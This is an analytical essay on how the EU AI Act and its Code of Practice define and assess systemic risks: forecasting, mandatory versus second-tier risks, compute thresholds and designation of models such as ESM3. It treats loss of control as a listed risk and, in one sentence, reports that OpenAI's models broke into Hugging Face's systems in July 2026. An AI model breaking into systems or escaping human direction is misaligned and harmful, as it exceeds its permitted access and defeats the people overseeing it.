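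A provider should not rely only on a straight-line extrapolation to forecast when the next tier will be reached, because AI might begin to speed up AI research. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues report that the median specialist gave a 20% chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two, while the median superforecaster gave 8%. Even the lower figure is high enough that a provider should say what it would do if the tier were reached several years earlier than forecast.

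Companies also have reasons to bias their estimates. A late date makes expensive safeguards look less urgent, while an early one can impress investors. The AI Office could discourage both by recording the dates and comparing them with what happened. Suppose providers submit 20 forecasts, each giving a model a 20% chance of reaching the next tier by a certain date. About four of the models should reach it in time. If 12 do, the providers underestimated how fast their models would improve. But one unexpected development could affect all 20 forecasts, so the AI Office should respond to such a result by asking for better methods, and wait for several years of results before calling a provider careless.

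### Telling a usable forecast from speculation

A regulator can put four questions to any forecast before relying on it:

- **Pathway:** what is the decisive step?
- **Date:** by when should the harm or capability appear, or how likely is it each year?
- **Indicator:** what could people observe beforehand that would raise or lower the estimate?
- **Track record:** how have earlier forecasts by the same people, or with the same method, turned out on similar questions?

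The forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028 can bear a fair amount of weight. They give a date and a possible pathway through beginners' laboratory work, and the forecasters said in advance how various trial results would change their estimates. The forecasters' record is mixed, which is a reason to use a wide range and to repeat the trial with current models. The tournament's figures for extinction by 2100 can bear much less weight. Participants imagined very different pathways, the date is too distant to help anyone plan, and no similar forecast has reached the date when it could be checked. Such figures may justify research, but they cannot establish that a particular duty's benefits outweigh its burdens.

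A milestone can seem precise but be hard to check. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises a regularly updated forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Outsiders can follow how the forecast changes through the published revisions, but they cannot easily observe which the company would rather keep. A regulator would therefore need a substitute measure, such as the share of engineering work that the company has handed over to AI.

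A forecast can be useful without a probability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give probabilities, but they make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. A provider that cannot honestly choose between 0.1% and 1% can similarly describe the pathway to harm, say what it expects to see within the next year if the danger is growing, and name the result that would change its mind.

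## Drawing the list of risks: closed, open or in two tiers

A forecast with a clear pathway, date and indicator can still leave open who has to act on it. Drafters must decide which risks every provider examines and which ones a provider examines only if its own model gives it a reason. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) screened 1,781 documents, selected 86 papers and sorted the systemic risks in them into 13 categories, ranging from environmental harm to loss of control. These categories reflect what researchers write about rather than how likely the harms are, but they give an idea of how much a drafter has to leave out. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice took three drafts and almost eight months to settle on four risks that every signatory of its safety chapter must assess.

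### Three ways to draw a list

A closed list names the risks that count and excludes all others. California's SB 53 comes close, because it counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves one of three behaviours. Developers know which risks to assess, and a regulator can compare them easily because they all assess the same ones. But a closed list covers only the risks its drafters thought of. Public mental health and the concentration of power appear in the final Code but not in the lists in any of its three drafts. If the drafters had closed the list in November 2024, providers could have ignored both.

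An open definition describes what makes a risk systemic and leaves each provider to identify the risks that fit. The AI Act on its own works this way, since Recital 110 gives only examples. An open definition covers a new risk as soon as it appears. But providers with similar models can reach different conclusions, and a provider that doesn't want to examine a risk can argue that the definition excludes it. The regulator then has to check each provider's reasoning from the beginning.

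A two-tier design combines a short mandatory list of risks with a wider duty to look for others, including new ones. Companies cannot exclude a listed risk by arguing that it does not apply to them.

| Design | Certainty | Coverage | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | High | Only what the drafters foresaw | Predictable, and small if the list is short |
| Open definition | Low | Wide on paper; depends on each provider's diligence | Hard to predict for providers, heavy for the regulator |
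| Two tiers | High for listed risks, low for the rest | Wide, if the duty to look further has force | A fixed core plus a search of varying size |

The difference in workload is large. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, final text, July 2025) suggests that at least 20 working days is suitable for most risks and evaluation methods. At 20 days each, one team evaluating risks in turn would need 80 working days for four risks and 260 for thirteen. That is about a full working year, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model. Several teams could work in parallel, but people who can test whether a model helps with pathogens are scarce.

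A longer list also means more work for the regulator. The European Commission expected the Code's safety rules to apply to only a few providers. If ten providers each had one new model, the AI Office's 38-person AI safety team would have to check 40 assessments under the short list and 130 under the long one.

### From six risks to four

The Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. The AI Office chose independent experts to write it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards. Companies, academics and civil society groups commented on each version.

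The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six systemic risks:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- automated AI research and development
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

Signatories had to treat all six risks as systemic. The wording that they "may identify further systemic risks" let any company treat the list as closed. The drafters had not settled what belonged on the list when they wrote it. They asked readers which criteria make a risk systemic, and how the Code should deal with sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. At that point, nobody seems to have doubted that discrimination was a systemic risk. That month, IEU Monitoring (2024) carried a question-and-answer text, apparently the Commission's own, that gave harmful discrimination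 at scale as an example.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept five risks. It folded automated AI research into loss of control, which it renamed "loss of human oversight". It limited discrimination to large-scale illegal discrimination that comes from a model's own tendencies, which excluded people deliberately using a model to discriminate. It also created a proper second tier. When looking for systemic risks, signatories now had to consider other risks, including model malfunction, dependence on a handful of models as single points of failure, and intimate images.

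The drafters also published their criteria with the second draft. Some came from the Act's definition, and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as how fast it spreads and whether it is reversible. The remaining three were practical: whether the risk is recognised in major international frameworks, whether a model provider can meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work has shown that at least parts of it can be assessed. The last of these favours risks that AI companies and researchers already study, though discrimination still met the criteria.

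In a note in the same draft, the AI Office suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider and a voluntary code reaches only those who sign it. The list stayed in the Code, so only the open definition applies to a company that refuses to sign. Oddly, this gives the companies least willing to cooperate the most room to argue over what counts as a systemic risk.

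The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March after 336 submissions on the second draft, moved discrimination into the second tier. The table shows how all four versions treat the main candidate risks.

| Candidate | November 2024 | Second draft | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence; chemical to nuclear risks; manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
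| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, under another name | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Possible cause of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory if large-scale and illegal | Second tier | Second tier |
| Intimate images made without consent | Open question | Second tier | Second tier | Second tier |
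| Duty to look for other risks | Signatories may do so | Signatories must consider them | Signatories must select those they can reasonably foresee, if specific to high-impact capabilities | Signatories must compile a list, analyse it and identify the systemic ones |

As the drafters shortened the mandatory list, they expanded the duty to consider risks outside it. Critics usually describe this history as a retreat, which is accurate for discrimination. Intimate images, however, were never on the mandatory list, so the drafters did not remove them from it in March 2025.

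The March draft was inconsistent about whether the second tier was mandatory, although many critics called it simply "optional". The measure itself stated that signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the drafters titled the relevant appendix "Other types of risks for potential consideration", and in their summary of changes they wrote of risks that providers "may choose" to assess. A company could have quoted passages in support of either reading. In July the drafters dropped that title and wrote that signatories "will" search for other risks.

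### Two camps, both appealing to observed harm

Hugging Face, which speaks for many small developers, made an early and detailed objection in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft. It complained that the list over-represented "remote and speculative risks". In its view, AI help with biological weapons was still a remote concern, loss of control had no clear definition or threat model, and automated AI research could at most make other risks worse. It considered cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, but doubted how far anyone could connect them to measurable features of a model.

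Hugging Face said the list missed unintentional harm from immature products used on a huge scale. For example, a model might write faulty code for critical software, or wrongly summarise the records used to decide whether someone receives unemployment benefits. In the company's view, the gap arose because drafters could most easily get large developers to agree on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which those developers' safety frameworks already covered.

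After the March draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers can measure and reduce. The company wanted the other three mandatory risks moved to the second tier, at least until the next review in two years. Loss of control, as the drafters defined it, seemed to the company "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. The company also worried that without an agreed scientific method, nobody can prove that they took enough care. Small open developers rely on such shared methods, whereas a large company can still produce a thick report on the subject without them.

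The company's judgement on loss of control looks worse in hindsight. If the drafters had taken its advice, loss of control would still have been in the second tier when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, although its place on the mandatory list did not prevent the break-in. The company's scepticism about biological risk is easier to defend, because AI-enabled biological attacks are still a forecast risk. The concern about small developers also remains reasonable, but it supports shared tests and lighter procedures more than it supports leaving a severe risk off the list.

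Civil society groups used the same kind of evidence to argue for a longer mandatory list. In late March 2025, 16 organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights, signed *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to the Commission. They quoted the first *International AI Safety Report*, which described several harms as already well established, including scams, intimate images made without consent, sexual images of children, biased outputs and privacy violations. None of these was a separate risk on the mandatory list. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris wrote in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025) that such harms are "already happening today".

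The Act's negotiators for the Parliament and the Council also objected, in a letter published on 25 March 2025. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators held that systemic risks need not come from a model's high-impact capabilities and can result simply from its large-scale adoption. The civil society letter adds that the negotiators considered such risks significant by nature and saw no need to narrow them further by severity. This is good evidence of what the negotiators wanted but weaker evidence of what the law means, because courts interpret the text that the legislators adopted, which contains the word "specific".

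These protests were less independent of one another than their number suggests. Lazaro Cabrera works for the European office of the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group that signed the letter and published its own analysis. Harris also signed the letter, and Caroli had advised the Parliament's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei.

The two camps did agree that the list resembled what large AI companies were already doing. The letter's signatories examined the company safety frameworks that the drafters had cited in an explanatory note and found that only one made a serious attempt to address human rights and sexual images of children. According to the letter, the drafters had defended their choice partly by saying that it would make compliance as easy as possible, since many companies already used such frameworks.

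Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". Their direct evidence is thin. At a workshop whose rules kept speakers anonymous, someone said that Europe had to reduce the demands on AI companies to avoid missing out on innovation. They also quote a passage from the March draft, but it concerns which risks need formal severity levels, not which risks a company must assess. The list may resemble the companies' frameworks because both reflect where the newest models differ most from older ones, rather than because of corporate pressure. Even so, a drafter who starts from existing company practice is unlikely to discover risks that companies have neglected.

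Observed harm, which both camps appealed to, does not explain the resulting list. If the drafters had chosen risks by evidence alone, they would have included cyber offence and discrimination and left out biological weapons. They kept biological weapons and dropped discrimination, so they must have used some other criterion.

### The drafters' answer

In March 2025 the drafters said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They called some of the omitted risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better, naming the Act's rules for AI systems, EU data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They kept a second tier because they wanted to avoid fixing too small a set of risks while so much was uncertain. The European Commission published these reasons with the draft.

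CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the first reason tests capability twice. A model must pass a capability threshold before its provider has any of these duties, and then each risk must also be specific to those capabilities. The second test may therefore exclude a risk that comes from the model's enormous number of users. CDT points out that providers must still report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a company may have to report a harm that it never had to look for in advance.

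This is a good criticism of the policy but a less convincing interpretation of the law, because the drafters of a code cannot delete a condition that the legislators wrote into the definition. The drafters' position matches what Hacker and colleagues reluctantly concluded about the Act itself.

CDT's second argument accepts the condition and holds that discrimination meets it. It cites research on prejudice against African American English, a dialect spoken mainly by descendants of enslaved people in the United States. Larger models understood the dialect better than smaller ones but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If this pattern holds for current models, at least one form of discrimination grows with capability, contrary to most of the evidence on bias. One dialect is a narrow basis for a claim about discrimination in general, but the finding gives providers a reason not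 to assume that more capable models are fairer.

The appeal to other laws is the weakest part of the drafters' case. CDT goes through them one by one:

- The AI Act's rules on fundamental rights mostly apply to high-risk AI systems, and a product can use a systemic-risk model without being high-risk. Even for high-risk products, the company that builds the product can do little about a bias in the model underneath.
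- Data protection authorities decide case by case whether data protection law applies to a model at all.
- The Digital Services Act's risk assessments bind only very large platforms and search engines, and many model providers run neither.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to large "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights.

The AI Act does not necessarily cover a risk because other laws leave it out, but nothing in the Act's definition exempts a risk that another law covers. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are crimes everywhere in the EU, and the drafters kept both on the list. CDT overstates its case once, when it claims that the March draft omitted environmental risk altogether, since the draft listed it in the second tier.

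Another argument is about who can assess a risk. In the second draft, the drafters asked whether assessment is possible "at the level of model providers". Hugging Face, from industry, applied much the same test, arguing that persuasion and manipulation depend too much on context for anyone to evaluate or reduce them in the model itself. Others made the same argument about discrimination, which they said arises in the finished product, where a bank or employer uses the model.

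The civil society letter replies that a model's training shapes its biases, so its provider can address them. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give a stronger example. Outside researchers found sexual images of children in LAION-5B, a large collection of training images, only because it was public. Most training data is secret, so often only the provider can check it. That check is a task at the level of the model, whatever happens later in the products built on it.

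If the drafters had applied the model-level test evenly, they would also have excluded manipulation, because its effects depend on the audience, the platform and the campaign at least as much as on the model. The case for manipulation on specificity is not especially strong either, since the right training can make even a small model persuasive. Of the four mandatory risks, manipulation is the hardest to justify by the drafters' own reasoning. It probably stayed on the list because it could damage elections quickly and because nearly every international document on AI risk includes it.

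### How Appendix 1 sorts a risk

The final Code contains the result in its Appendix 1. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by an organisation that took part in the drafting, describes the first task as compiling a list of risks from the types in the appendix. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. The signatory lists risks that its model could cause and that could be systemic. It starts from five types, which cover harm to fundamental rights, public health, public security, people's safety and society as a whole. It also takes into account incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.
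2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The appendix names 37 possible sources, such as the ability to plan far ahead, a tendency to discriminate, and the number of users.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.
4. It adds the four specified systemic risks, whatever the first three steps produced.

For the first step, Samwald and colleagues give about a dozen examples that signatories "will draw upon". These include major accidents, critical infrastructure, public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes, the concentration of power, sexual images of children, and intimate images made without consent. Most of what the critics wanted is therefore in the Code, but only as a starting point for analysis, with no guaranteed place in the result.

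In the third step, three "essential characteristics" matter most. They restate the Act's definition: specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. The appendix adds six "contributing characteristics":

- the risk increases with the model's capabilities or emerges at the frontier
- it increases with the model's reach
- it can materialise faster than people can respond
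- it can set off other risks or chain reactions
- the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm

The Code does not specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs, or whether clearly having all six can make up for doubt about an essential characteristic, though the word "essential" suggests that it cannot.

It is also unclear how the essential and contributing characteristics fit together. Being "specific" to high-impact capabilities is essential, while increasing with capability is only contributing, so the drafters must have thought that these are different things. Yet the prevailing test for "specific" is already whether the risk is higher in the most advanced models. The contributing characteristic adds little if passing that test is enough, and otherwise the Code leaves open what more a risk needs. Reach is also only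 a contributing characteristic. The drafters acknowledged that it makes a risk worse, as the negotiators had insisted, but it cannot replace specificity.

None of this matters for the four specified risks, because a signatory has to assess them without first deciding whether they are systemic. Samwald and colleagues define them as follows:

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing the possible damage |
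| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Small changes in these definitions affect legal certainty. Under the March draft, a risk of manipulation existed if nobody could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that a product built on the model could use manipulative or deceptive techniques. Hardly any chatbot would meet that standard. The July definition drops it and focuses on large populations and important decision-makers, which gives companies a better idea of what to test.

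The Code's definition of loss of control became broader between March and July. The March version referred to large-scale threats to safety or security, or to other systemic risks that might follow. The July version has no such condition, so, read literally, it would cover a model that occasionally ignores an instruction to stop. A sensible signatory would take the missing requirement of scale from the Act's definition of systemic risk, in line with the Code's guidance for cases of doubt.

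The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. This gives signatories less certainty than the "presumption of conformity" CSET describes, which means that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. A signatory that assesses the four specified risks thoroughly but dismisses all others in a paragraph may therefore still be found not to comply.

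### Two candidates put to the test

Intimate images made without consent are a well-documented harm, and the Code mentions them by name. Hugging Face gives outages caused by faulty AI-written code as an example of a better-grounded risk, and these fall under the Code's reference to critical sectors and infrastructure. The company illustrates their scale with the global computer outage of 2024, which began with a failure at the security firm CrowdStrike, but does not blame AI for that outage. A comparable outage caused by AI-written code would be a forecast risk with a clear pathway. The entries below are one reasonable reading of the appendix, and a provider or the AI Office could dispute several of them.

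| Characteristic | Intimate images made without consent | Outages from faulty AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| **Essential:** specific to high-impact capabilities | Probably not; much older models can make them | Arguable |
| **Essential:** significant impact on the EU market | Yes if rights count as part of the market, doubtful if only economic damage does | Yes, if critical services fail |
| **Essential:** can spread at scale through the value chain | Yes, through "undressing" apps built on a model | Yes, if many companies use the same model to write code |
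| Increases with capability | Somewhat, as images and video become more realistic | Yes, because companies trust better models with more |
| Increases with reach | Yes | Yes |
| Faster than the response | Yes | Yes |
| Sets off other harms | Seldom beyond the victims and the people around them | Yes, when one service depends on another |
| Hard to reverse | Yes, since nobody can recall every copy | Usually not; engineers can restore most systems |
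| A few people or events can do great damage | Yes | Yes, one faulty update may be enough |

Intimate images have most of the contributing characteristics but probably lack the first essential one. A provider could leave them out of its systemic risks and defend the decision, even though thousands of people may already have been harmed. An advocate for the victims would answer that the newest models can turn a single photograph into a convincing video, which older models could not do well. That would make the risk "specific" if the AI Office treats realistic video as a new level of risk rather than a better version of an old one. The new ban on systems that generate such material makes the question less urgent for this harm, but it will come up again for others.

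A more reliable model can cause more outages because companies trust it with more work. Suppose an older model writes 1,000 changes to critical software each year, and one change in 10,000 causes a serious outage. That makes 0.1 outages a year. With a newer model, only one change in 100,000 causes an outage, but companies now trust it with a million changes a year. They should expect ten outages a year, a hundred times as many as before.

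A provider might reply that these outages result from its customers' failure to test their software, and that careless people can misuse any tool. Hugging Face would answer that companies sell these models as capable of writing secure code for critical systems, so the capability creates the exposure. That seems the better argument. Nobody would let a weak model change a payment network's software unsupervised, so the risk exists on a large scale only because of what the most advanced models can do.

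The appendix makes it easier to include an outage that AI-written code has not yet caused than a form of abuse that is already common. The drafters could have softened this only by stretching the word "specific", but they could have made the second tier easier to check, and a later version of the Code still could. If every signatory had to explain briefly in writing why it does or does not consider each of the dozen examples a systemic risk, the AI Office could compare the answers. Writing a page of reasons on intimate images takes far less work than 20 days of testing, and the requirement would make it harder for a company to leave the subject out.

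## Deciding which models are covered

Only providers of models in the AI Act's systemic-risk tier have to assess the listed risks. A model usually enters that tier because its training took a very large amount of computation. This can happen before anyone has seen the model cause harm, and even before it is finished. The rule therefore relies on two forecasts, that a very large training run will produce an unusually capable model and that such a model may cause large-scale harm. The first forecast has better evidence, because test scores tend to rise with training computation.

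### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which sets the classification rule, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The figure measures the total computation used in training, not the speed of the computers.

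The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will pass it. Companies plan their computing needs in advance, so they may have to notify while the model is still in training.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider.
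3. The Commission accepts or rejects these arguments. If it rejects them, the model stays in the tier.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.
5. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

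The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. Prighter's online copy, *Annex XIII*, first lists the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data, the amount of computation, and the kinds of input and output. Other criteria concern capabilities, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end-users is also a criterion. The annex sets no threshold for it, though Carey gives one of a million.

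Carey also points out that it is unclear from the annex how to weigh the criteria against one another. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission gives a preliminary indication that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for models that run AI agents. The Commission can therefore respond to a new kind of danger without a new law, but a provider below the threshold cannot work out whether its model will be designated.

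### The arithmetic of the threshold

A provider can estimate training computation by multiplying three numbers:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to correct the error.

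| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated computation | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost four times the threshold |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | About 22% below it |

The Qwen model was trained on more text than the Llama model but has far fewer parameters. Another five trillion or so tokens would have put it over the threshold, but they are very unlikely to have made it a danger to society. A model can cross any numerical threshold without a comparable increase in risk.

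Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above the computation threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, sometimes has to infer a model's computation from test scores because the company has not disclosed enough. When it tested this method on models whose computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, although the true figure is below it. The rule therefore depends on providers' own records. The AI Office can ask providers for information, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

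Training computation is also becoming a less reliable sign of what a model can do. Developers can get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, which adds nothing to the training total. More efficient training methods also produce the same abilities with less computation.

### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers that probably passed 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the present total is certainly higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP, ten times the Act's threshold. Its median projection is about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 projection ranges from 61 to 528, depending on investment and on how many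 companies can afford large training runs. More models will pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP than these projections count.

The chairs of the Code of Practice's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement by them that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the Code. Their examples of the models they had in mind were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They thought the 10^25 threshold might have been right when the Act passed, but warned that within a few years it could cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier.

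Epoch AI's 12 developers would still fit within the chairs' range, and some of them may not offer their models in the EU. But the assumption will fail if the number of providers grows along with the number of models. The Code calls for extensive evaluations, outside assessors and strong security, which a handful of very rich companies can afford. A smaller company that trains a model just above the threshold in 2028 would face the same demands, even though its model might be several years behind the best ones.

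The AI Office would struggle too. Stan reported in July 2026 that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. With 200 models in the tier, each person would be responsible for five or six. The chairs wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

### Testing models instead

Testing what a model can do would be closer to the legal definition than measuring the computation used to train it. Article 51 already allows this, since it refers to "indicators and benchmarks" for high-impact capabilities. But a provider can run such tests only once the model exists, whereas it knows the planned computation months earlier. Someone also has to choose the tests and replace them when the best models all reach the top score.

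General capability tests can also miss specific dangers. Vanschoren's study for the Joint Research Centre therefore proposes two triggers, one for general capability and one for results on safety benchmarks. To limit the cost, only models that exceed a capability threshold, or that companies intend for high-risk fields, would get the most thorough safety tests. Vanschoren also wants human experts to attack the models.

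The proposal would base coverage partly on demonstrated hazards and less on a forecast from computation. If a model must be found risky on both measures to be covered, a mediocre model that is unusually helpful to attackers stays outside the tier. If either measure is enough, many older models could be covered, and the AI Office would have more work than under the present threshold.

Safety results are also easier to change than training computation. A provider can improve a model's score by training it to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who obtains the model's weights may be able to undo that training. The tests would have to include versions without safeguards. Otherwise, a provider could leave the tier with a model that is safe only as long as nobody tampers with it. Researchers are also still developing benchmarks for biological weapons, although Vanschoren considers those for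 cybersecurity quite mature.

### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study in the same series, argues for counting the people who use a model directly. The researchers are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that always leans the same way on a political question may affect each user only slightly. Across a hundred million users, these small effects could change public opinion, even if the model is not especially advanced.

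Röttger and colleagues see no consensus on how likely catastrophic risks from frontier capabilities are, but they say risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". They concede that the risks from reach are probably less severe.

That judgement is plausible but goes further than the evidence given for it, which is that chatbots are widely used and that models can be biased. Neither fact shows that a particular model has changed what a society believes. For this to count as an observed harm, someone would still have to trace such a change to a model.

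One proposal for measuring reach would have providers above a certain size report monthly user numbers, counting both people who use a chatbot and those who use the model through other companies' software. But a provider cannot count everyone who runs a downloaded copy, and user numbers are available only after release.

The law is a bigger obstacle because Article 3(65) requires a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities, even though Recital 111 describes a significant impact due to reach as an alternative to those capabilities and Annex XIII includes reach among its criteria. Even if the Commission did designate a model because of its reach, the provider's duties might not address the danger. A provider following the Code would have to examine biological weapons and loss of control, but could conclude that political bias is not a systemic risk and stop assessing it.

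| Criterion | When the provider knows the result | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before or during training | Efficient or specialised models that are dangerous |
| General capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Specific dangers in models with average scores |
| Safety benchmarks | Once there is a model to test | Dangers for which nobody has written a test |
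| Number of users | After release | Severe misuse by a few people |

### ESM3, a biology model that may fall outside

ESM3 works with proteins rather than human language. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. Researchers can use the model to design proteins for medicine, but some biosecurity experts fear that such models could also help someone design a biological weapon.

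ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, while users reach the larger ones through an online service that filters dangerous requests. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* divides a biological attack into seven steps and finds that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. The researchers based these judgements on the model's documentation, and nobody has tested them experimentally. The paper also cites other researchers who doubt that today's biological models add much to the real danger. The risk is at most a forecast, and it is less well supported than the risk from chatbots that give laboratory advice.

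The Act would have trouble covering the model even if the evidence became stronger. Epoch AI found no biology model above 10^25 FLOP. The paper reports that training the smallest ESM3 on 771 billion tokens took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but that figure cannot be right for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. By the usual formula, one pass through the data takes 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion, or about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The published figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better, if its training went through the data a little more than twice.

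The correction matters because of a second, lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The largest ESM3 model meets the compute criterion but not the output criterion. The freely available version, which has the fewest safeguards, probably meets neither, so it is the furthest from being covered by the law.

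The Commission could try to designate ESM3 under Article 51. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input and output, so the legislators must have considered such models. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and the guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside that category. The guidelines make an exception for a model that does not meet the usual criteria but still performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Until the Commission or a court decides, it is unclear whether designing, comparing and predicting proteins counts as a wide range.

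*The Case for ESM3* proposes several remedies. The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while dropping or loosening the language condition in its guidelines. Legislators could allow the designation of models that are not general-purpose, which would be more robust but slow. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, but these would not stop misuse inside the EU. Changing the guidelines seems the best start, because they are not binding and the Commission can revise them alone. The new condition would need to be narrow enough to exclude weather-forecasting models.

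### Carey's objection to the thresholds

Carey thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of number. The Act sets several levels of risk for AI systems, but it treats a general-purpose model as either carrying systemic risk or not. In his view, the law therefore gives up much of the proportionality that a risk-based approach should provide.

He then argues that the tests for systemic risk are backward-looking, although legislators meant them to be future-proof. The compute threshold and the definition of high-impact capabilities are both based on the performance of earlier models, and when the Commission revises a threshold, it must again rely on what it has already observed. He calls the thresholds "permanently anchored in the past". He also rejects two assumptions behind them, that models below the line are harmless and that risk grows in proportion to computation. A small model built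 into critical infrastructure might be dangerous, while a much larger one might pose no systemic risk.

Carey concludes from this that uncertainty has become part of the law. People rely on law to know what to expect, but the legislators wrote these rules to change as the facts change. Companies can predict the procedure for changing them but not the outcome. Regulators and courts must also find experts in a field where the science is unsettled and turn their views into law. Carey compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the practice because catching the large fish removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring.

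Carey finally argues that a company that passes the 10^25 threshold learns that it has duties but not which harm it is supposed to prevent, and that the benchmarks in Annex XIII do not help. The company has to work this out from the Code and its own assessments, so providers end up helping to define the risk. He argues that this favours measurable risks, and cites the move of fundamental rights to the second tier in the Code's third draft as an example. A product built on a covered model may have only light duties, even though people encounter the risk through the product. Carey does not conclude that the EU should leave these models unregulated, and he accepts that stricter rules for products could overburden small firms.

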